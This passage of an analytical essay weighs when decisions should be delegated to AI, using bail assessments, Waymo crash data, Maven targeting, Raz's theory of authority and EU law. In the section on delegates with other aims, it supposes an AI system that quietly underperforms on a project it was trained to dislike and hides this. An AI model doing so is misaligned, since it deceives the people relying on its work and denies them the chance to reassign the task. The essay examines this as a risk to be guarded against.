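Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, about the same number in each would have caused no trouble if released. If that number is 750, the judge alone set bail unnecessarily for 150 people, and the judge with the assessment for 140. If it is 700, the figures are 100 and 90. The true number is unknown, but in both cases the judge with the assessment set bail unnecessarily for 10 fewer people. Adding the 5 fewer offences among people released gives 15 fewer errors with the assessment. The method assumes that the assessment affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

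Working out what would happen if the assessment replaced the judge is harder, because no one in the trial had their case decided that way. Where the two agree, replacing the judge changes nothing. Among the 943 cases the judge decided without the assessment, they disagreed in two ways:

- The judge released 195 people for whom the assessment recommended bail. The records show how these people behaved.
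- The judge set bail for 89 people whom the assessment would have released. Nobody can know how they would have behaved.

The researchers can still calculate a best and a worst case. Suppose 10 of the 195 went on to commit a violent crime, about the same rate as in the whole sample. The assessment would have been right about those 10 and wrong about the other 185, a net 175 more errors than the judge. If none of the 89 would have committed a violent crime, the assessment makes 89 fewer errors than the judge on that group, and if all of them would have, it makes 89 more. In total, the assessment makes 86 more errors than the judge in the best case and 264 more in the worst.

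In their own calculation, Ben-Michael and colleagues used the real outcomes and drew on both groups to narrow the range further. They found that the assessment alone would have set unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge, and would have made significantly more errors overall in predicting violent crime. They also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide from the same facts. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors. The 2025 journal version reports the same conclusions.

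These results depend on how much weight each kind of error gets. For violent crime, the data favour the judge over the assessment alone if an unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. At a weight of 0.1, which treats the violent crime as ten times worse than the unnecessary bail, the data don't show which is better. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge only if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the assessment alone.

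The second formula also reflects how much risk the county will tolerate, so its harshness may come from where officials set the threshold, even if the underlying predictions are good. That could explain why the formula did worse here, when formulas have usually matched or beaten experts in decades of studies. Llama 3, which is far behind current models, received only the facts that go into the assessment. The analysis also uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, in a single county.

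*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, supports the finding that advice made little difference. It concludes that AI tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Driverless cars in cities and on freeways

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, delegates driving completely. Its cars carry passengers with no one at the wheel, and no person reviews a turn or a stop before it happens. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles this way.

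Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |

Waymo calculates the crash rates itself, but uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them, which works in its favour. The adjusted human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against Waymo's 0.67. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

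The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police than human drivers did (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. According to Carrier Management (2026), the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The study's full paper, *Rise of the machines*, also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

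Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue against keeping physicians in the loop by analogy with driverless cars. They say that people driving cars with automatic safety features still kill 70% more people than Waymo would. The evidence on deaths is much thinner than the evidence on injuries. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about three in the distance Waymo had covered. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see another limit in the data, which come from urban roads Waymo had mapped in advance.

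Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have had safety problems. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a section of US Route 101 that was closed for construction (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). On Interstate 280, another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November. The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 incident. It then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway service in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned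 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Nobody could have predicted this from the city record, because a system that is much safer than people on roads where it has been measured can still be unsafe on roads where it hasn't. The three cars also show how software errors differ from human ones. A driver who misreads a row of cones affects one car, but every car running the same software may misread it in the same way.

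Still, the failure was easy to notice and contain. People could see the cars in the wrong place, a driver filmed one of them, and the state withdrew permission for freeways but let the city service continue.

### Targeting in the war with Iran

The US military's use of the Maven targeting system is the hardest case to assess, because much of the relevant evidence is secret or disputed. Maven, built by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) covers press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

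Those explanations remain allegations. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

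Formally, the military delegated nothing, though the approvals may not have been real oversight. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, since many people can check targets at once and planners can prepare them before a war starts.

If the officials are right, targets were produced faster than people could check them, and the argument from overload contributed to this. Automating the gathering and analysis of information can reduce the load on the people who decide, or it can give them far more decisions to make. Suppose 20 officers each spend 12 hours a day reviewing targets. With 50 targets a day, they have almost five hours of officer time for each. If software finds 1,000 a day, they have about 14 minutes for each. The same software could instead have helped them check 50 targets more thoroughly.

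Outdated intelligence would also be hard to catch at that point. An officer who checks a target against the same old record the software used will find a match, and the error would become obvious only after the strike.

### What separates the cases

| Case | What was delegated | Measure of success | When errors show | Can anyone undo them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Each dose change, within a clinician's rules | Blood sugar before breakfast | By the next morning | Usually, with a lower dose |
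| Bail | Nothing in practice; researchers calculated the effect | Missed court dates and new crimes | After release; never for unnecessary bail | Time spent in jail is lost |
| City driving | All of the driving | Crashes per mile | At once | An injury is permanent, but Waymo can change the software |
| Freeway driving | All of the driving | Not covered by Waymo's comparison | At once | The state can withdraw permission |
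| Maven | Officially nothing; disputed in practice | No agreed public measure | After the strike | No |

The clearest difference between these cases is how soon errors become visible. Insulin dosing and city driving, the two clear successes, quickly produce fairly complete evidence of mistakes. Judges and courts never learn when bail was unnecessary, and a targeting error may stay hidden until people have died. The freeway failures only partly follow this pattern, because Waymo's errors were obvious immediately. Quick feedback did not prevent those errors, but it let the state intervene before anyone was hurt.

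The other three points separate the successes from the failures less well. Waymo's delegation is far broader than the insulin trial's, yet both worked. Neither a fatal crash nor a mistaken strike can be undone, although a company that learns of its errors quickly can correct the software before they recur many times. A good measure of success matters, but it is hard to distinguish from feedback, because feedback reveals errors only if someone has a way to recognise them.

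Five cases can't prove that feedback determines whether delegation works. They differ in too many other ways, including the kind of software, the stakes and, in war, an enemy with reasons to hide what it is doing. Agreement about what counts as a good result could explain the pattern just as well. People agree on this for blood sugar and crashes, but disagree about how many unnecessary bail requirements are worth one prevented crime.

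Some failures are also less likely to be noticed than others. If Dane County had let the assessment decide, it would have set cash bail for more people, and some would have stayed in jail because they could not pay. With fewer defendants free to offend, recorded crime among them might have fallen, and the county could have called the change a success. A list of known failures will leave out some of the worst, because a failed delegation can look successful when no one sees its errors.

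## Which decisions should people keep even when AI is more accurate?

Step 5 of the argument for delegation is that whoever decides better should decide. An accuracy test can show which of two decision-makers more often reaches a given target, but not who should choose the target or who should answer for a mistake.

### Predicting an outcome and valuing it

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), divides a decision into two parts. The first is prediction, which estimates how likely each possible situation is. The second is working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. The paper calls this second part "judgment", but *valuation* is a clearer name.

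In one example, a machine's report on a scan gives a lump in a patient's liver a 33.3% chance of being malignant. An invasive examination would settle the question, and the doctor could remove a cancer at the same time. If the harm of an unnecessary examination is 1 and the harm of a missed cancer is *k*, examining is better when 0.333*k* > 0.667, which means a missed cancer is more than twice as bad. Almost anyone would choose the examination. If the chance were 2%, a missed cancer would have to be more than 49 times as bad, and a 40-year-old parent and a frail 85-year-old might reasonably make different choices.

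Better prediction removes some of these disagreements. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a bank checking a card payment. If the bank knows the payment is honest, it approves it, and if it knows the payment is fraudulent, it refuses it. The bank only has to weigh the risk of insulting a customer against the risk of paying a thief when it is unsure.

Other disagreements would remain even if AI predictions were perfect. Suppose an AI system could predict with certainty that a patient with throat cancer would live ten more years with surgery but lose their natural voice, or live eight more years with radiotherapy and keep it. Someone would still have to decide whether two more years of life are worth losing a voice, and the patient is the obvious person to do it.

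Kahneman replied that a program could learn what people value by watching what they choose. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, accept that this may happen. Each time a person overrules the machine, it gains an example of that person's valuation, and with enough examples it can predict the next valuation. They expect this to work badly for rare events and where people keep their information private. Employees who think they are training their replacement may also spoil the examples. But Agrawal and his coauthors also note that people's valuations are biased, so relying on them less might improve some decisions.

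DeVita's *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* describes a proposal for allocating donated kidneys. Researchers would survey people about which facts should count, remove answers that reflect bias, and train an AI system on the rest. Medical compatibility and time on the waiting list would count, and race would not. People disagree about whether a history of alcohol abuse should count. An AI system might predict the majority view very accurately, but someone with the authority to do so would still have to decide whether that view should settle who gets a kidney. DeVita's own objection is that moral knowledge comes from living among other people. That objection is weaker, because a system might predict people's values well without having acquired them in the same way.

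### Speaking for a patient who cannot

Patients who can no longer express a wish are a hard case for Kahneman's view. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to build an AI agent that would speak for such patients on whether to attempt resuscitation. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, told the agent what mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they made their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation. The agent based its recommendations on what they had told it at the start and on their answers from the previous scenario.

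Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%, but in nine of those it had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen. It matched their original choice in 56 cases, or 75%. In the individual choices that Sim and colleagues list, the agent matched 44 of the 60 made after the first scenario, only one more than a rule that repeated each person's previous answer would have matched.

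The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret. The agent may have helped people see what they cared about, and one participant said it gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". Or a fluent explanation may have persuaded them, as it did many people in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Some people's reasons for their choices would also be hard for any system to guess. One mother chose resuscitation in most scenarios, although she knew it seldom works, because she wanted her children to know that someone had tried.

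The case for the agent is that the patient can no longer decide. A relative usually has to guess, and Sim and colleagues cite research in which relatives and other stand-ins misstated the patient's wishes about a third of the time. One participant's mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else. Six of the fifteen participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. The study did not compare the agent with relatives, so it cannot show which would do better. It does suggest that AI could help people work out and record their wishes while they still can, which would leave the patient to judge what matters.

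### Values that arrive with the software

An organisation that buys an AI system also gets the values its developer trained into it. Park tested how firmly these values hold, using 20 business dilemmas that each had one option fitting the values AI developers say they train for and one serving the company's immediate interests. In one dilemma, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Park put each dilemma to each model 50 times in neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a warning that the company was close to bankruptcy.

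| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured the developer's values, neutral wording | Times pressure reversed that preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training in the developer's values | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| The same model after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

A company can estimate in advance how hard a recommendation will be to change. If *p* is the share of neutral runs in which the model favours an option, Park measures the shift needed to reverse it as

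½ ln(0.5/*p*) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − *p*)).

This gives 0.51 when *p* is 90% and 1.61 when *p* is 99%, so a model's answer is much harder to change when the model almost always gives it. Pressure reversed the trained Llama model's answer in two of the four dilemmas with the lowest values and in none of the nine with the highest.

Park also had the two Llama models rank the claims of shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and the environment. The training cut the share of rankings that put shareholders first from 69% to 28%, and raised the share that put customers first from 8% to 42%. The model now favored customers over shareholders, but the overall imbalance between the groups hardly changed.

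Firmness can be useful. A system that will not recommend shipping contaminated food to save a company from bankruptcy may be better than the company's managers, and all the pressures in Park's experiment favoured the company's interests. Firmness becomes a problem when an organisation has a good reason to depart from the developer's values. Park imagines an organisation that must by law allocate scarce medical resources on clinical criteria, but whose AI system cannot endorse the result because of its training against discrimination. The experiment used deliberately simple instructions and small models that are now dated, so its percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. But a company can repeat the test on any system it plans to buy to learn how firm that system is, which an accuracy score would not show.

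Park also raises the possibility, which the experiments did not test, that managers hand over contested decisions, such as how much safety to trade for speed, because the AI system's answer ends the argument. Decisions that people used to negotiate then look like technical results, and the organisation may gradually lose the ability to settle such conflicts itself.

Limited attention matters most here, because no one can weigh the values in every decision. In the 2018 model by Agrawal and colleagues, a person who monitors more kinds of decision gets worse at spotting considerations the machine has left out. Suppose a doctor oversees 100 decisions, each with one such consideration. If the doctor misses it, the outcome is 10 points worse in 25 of the decisions and 1 point worse in the other 75. A doctor who watches all 100 spots a fifth of the considerations, which saves 0.2 × (250 + 75) =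 65 points. Watching only the 25 important decisions raises the share spotted there to three fifths and saves 0.6 × 250 = 150 points.

The doctor should therefore leave 75 decisions to the machine, even though they would have improved some of them. Agrawal and colleagues also show that when important decisions become more common, the person should watch fewer kinds of decision in order to judge those well. This may be the best version of the argument from overload, because it applies even when the person could improve on the machine's decisions. However, it supports handing over the decisions with the least at stake and keeping the rest.

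### When is it right to defer?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how anyone can be justified in submitting to another's will. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, defends an answer he called the service conception. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two main conditions:

- **The normal justification thesis:** people would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
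- **The independence condition:** on the matter in question, it is more important to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.

Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well and does not care about the toys has good reason to follow the board. If deciding such matters for herself were an important exercise of her autonomy, the second condition might fail.

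The normal justification thesis supports much of the argument from overload. A doctor already has reason to want patients to recover. If an AI system's choices serve that aim better than the doctor's own, the doctor should follow them. Raz also held that an authority's instruction replaces a person's own reasons rather than adding to them. A doctor who treated a superior AI system this way would avoid the mistakes people make when they blend its answer with their own.

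But Raz's thesis requires more than an AI system that beats an unaided doctor. If a doctor with a good summary would do better than the system, obeying the system is not the best way to serve the patient. Raz also required that people be able to know that an authority meets the conditions. Overloaded people cannot check each answer, so they would have to rely on the system's track record. Such a record can show whether insulin doses were right, but it cannot show whether bail was unnecessary.

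Overload has no bearing on the independence condition. Someone choosing a career or a husband may have far more information than they can take in and still have good reason to choose for themselves, even if they choose worse. But this exception protects fewer decisions than it seems to, because the doctors, judges and analysts in the argument from overload are mostly deciding about other people. Choosing between surgery and radiotherapy is part of running the patient's own life, which gives the patient a reason to keep that decision. A doctor reading the scan or an analyst sorting a company's security alerts has no such reason.

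Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people in high-stakes jobs have a duty to use their own judgment, and that deferring to a machine against evidence they have seen compromises it. This is persuasive when a doctor can see that the machine is wrong about a particular patient. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because the duty presumably exists to protect patients, and a doctor who knows that the system protects them better seems to have a duty to follow it.

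Raz's test does not always give an answer. Placani points out that there may be no common measure for comparing a better result with the value of deciding for oneself, such as extra months of life with having chosen one's own treatment. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) makes the more basic objection that the benefits of obeying are the wrong kind of reason for authority. For example, a neighbour has no right to give you orders just because they would manage your savings better than you do.

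That matters little to a person who follows an AI system by choice and can stop, but much more to a defendant or benefit claimant who never agreed to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most political philosophers distinguish authority that people obey from authority that is justified. Officials may routinely follow an AI system that has only the first kind. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether those with power over them use it legitimately. A secret bail formula could fail that requirement even if it were very accurate.

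### Someone to answer for it

Organisations often respond to this concern by making a person responsible for what the system does. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can end up absorbing the blame and protecting the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

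Hill distinguishes authority, which is permission to commit an organisation, from accountability, which is an obligation to explain a decision to people who can question it. An executive may have authority but be unable to meet that obligation, because the assumptions behind a recommendation were lost before it reached them. Someone has then formally approved a decision that nobody in the organisation can explain.

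In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee these algorithms. Green argues that people cannot do what the policies expect, as the evidence on missed errors also suggests, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate. An agency can point critics to the official who signs off on each decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

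The risk in Green's approach is that a government might drop a weak human check before building anything better. Even a weak check stops some errors, and without it people would have no protection.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data. Having a person approve the result as a formality may not avoid Article 22, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score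 can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The EU AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, lending and policing as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

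Neither article reserves these decisions entirely for people. Article 22 permits full delegation under some conditions, and Article 14 generally requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that a person approve every case. Article 14 also lists what overseers must be able to do but does not specify how many errors they must catch, so a company could meet much of the list and still have only the nominal oversight that Green criticises.

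When staff time is scarce, reviewing appeals can be a better use of it than having a person sign off on every case. Suppose an agency has 1,000 benefit claims to decide and 1,000 minutes of staff time. It can give every claim one minute, or let software decide and give 20 minutes to each of 50 people who appeal. But people appeal only if they know something is wrong and have the energy to fight it, so the agency would also need to check a random sample of uncontested claims.

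Those who favour delegation can add that an organisation can be accountable without an individual behind each decision. A company can pay compensation, and a regulator can withdraw its permission, as California did with Waymo on freeways. Investigators can rerun a case through software with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a judge. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason to keep an answerable organisation and a real right of appeal than to keep a person on every case.

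### When the delegate has other aims

Raz thought that an authority should act mainly on the reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Agrawal and colleagues similarly assume in their 2018 model that the machine, unlike a human subordinate, has no conflicting interests. This may be false, because Park showed that training can give a model priorities its users did not choose.

Suppose a company gives an AI system equally difficult coding tasks for two research projects. The system completes 30% of the tasks for the first project. Its training has left it averse to the second, so it holds back without telling anyone and completes only 20%. Someone who saw only the second project would have little reason to suspect this, because the system fails most tasks this hard even when it tries.

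Hidden poor work of this kind is worse than an open refusal for anyone delegating a decision, because a manager who knows that a system has refused can give the job to someone else.

People also do poor work on tasks they dislike and hide it, and a doctor may favour a treatment that pays well. AI systems are easier to check in one way, because researchers can give them thousands of matched tasks, which no employee would tolerate. But researchers have to suspect a difference before they can design a comparison to reveal it. The risk of missing one matters most for decisions about AI itself, such as whether a system is safe to release or when to switch it off, because those are the decisions where any aims a system has are most likely to conflict with its users' aims. People have reason to keep those decisions even when a system is very accurate, much as a company does not let its managers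 audit their own accounts.

### One error, many users

Accuracy figures also don't show whether errors happen together. Suppose 1,000 patients at different hospitals have the same rare disease. In the first row of the table, a different doctor sees each patient, and each doctor independently has a 10% chance of missing the disease. In the second row, every hospital uses the same AI system, which has a 5% chance of missing the disease in all 1,000 patients.

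| Who makes the diagnosis | Average number missed | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 doctors | 100 | Usually between 80 and 120 missed |
| One AI system | 50 | None missed, or all 1,000 |

The AI system misses the disease 5% of the time, half as often as a doctor. But doctors do better if patients get a second opinion. Two independent doctors both miss the disease only 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10), while a second hospital with the same AI system repeats the first one's mistake, so the miss rate stays at 5%.

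In practice, doctors share some mistakes because they learn from the same textbooks, and an AI system seldom misses every case of a disease. Using two different AI systems would help, but perhaps less than expected, since Shi and colleagues found that two leading models shared more errors with each other than with people. Values can spread in the same way. If most companies in an industry buy the same model, they also adopt the same priorities between shareholders and customers.

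The reply is that a shared error is easier to correct. If hospitals pool their results, the same mistake in a thousand places is easier to notice than a hundred scattered ones, and the developer can fix every copy at once, whereas retraining a thousand doctors takes years. This works only if somebody sees the errors and there is time to fix them.

Whether to keep people in a decision also depends on whether failures do more harm when they happen together. Fifty missed diagnoses a year do about the same damage whether they come together or apart, so average accuracy is a fair guide for decisions like these. But if the security software at every hospital in a region fails on the same night, there is nowhere to send the patients. Where such failures are possible, it can be worth keeping some people, or some different software, even if that lowers average accuracy.

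### What it costs to keep a worse decider

Keeping a person for any of these reasons has a downside, usually for somebody other than the decision-maker. In the example that began this comparison, a doctor working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right and an AI system gets 85, so a hospital that keeps the doctor working alone so that someone is accountable gets 15 more cases wrong in every 100. In the insulin trial, patients whose clinicians kept control of each dose waited far longer for the right one.

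People also have many of the faults that count against AI. Relatives misstate a patient's wishes, and professionals can have aims of their own. Inconsistent decisions are hard to justify to the people they affect, because the same doctor might have decided differently the day before. A fair comparison requires checking both people and AI for these faults.

Whether people should keep a decision depends partly on who would be harmed by the additional errors. Patients can turn down a more accurate AI system for themselves, just as they can refuse an operation that would probably help them, and Raz's independence condition explains why others should respect that. A hospital that turns the system down for all its patients is not exercising their independence, so it needs a reason it could give to those who will be misdiagnosed as a result.

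The larger the gap in accuracy, the stronger the reason for keeping a person has to be. If the AI system got 851 cases in 1,000 right and the doctor got 850, keeping the doctor would mean one extra error, and many patients might accept that to have a person who can explain the decision to them. If keeping the doctor meant 15 extra errors in every 100 cases, the hospital would do better to use the AI system and find another way to explain its decisions.
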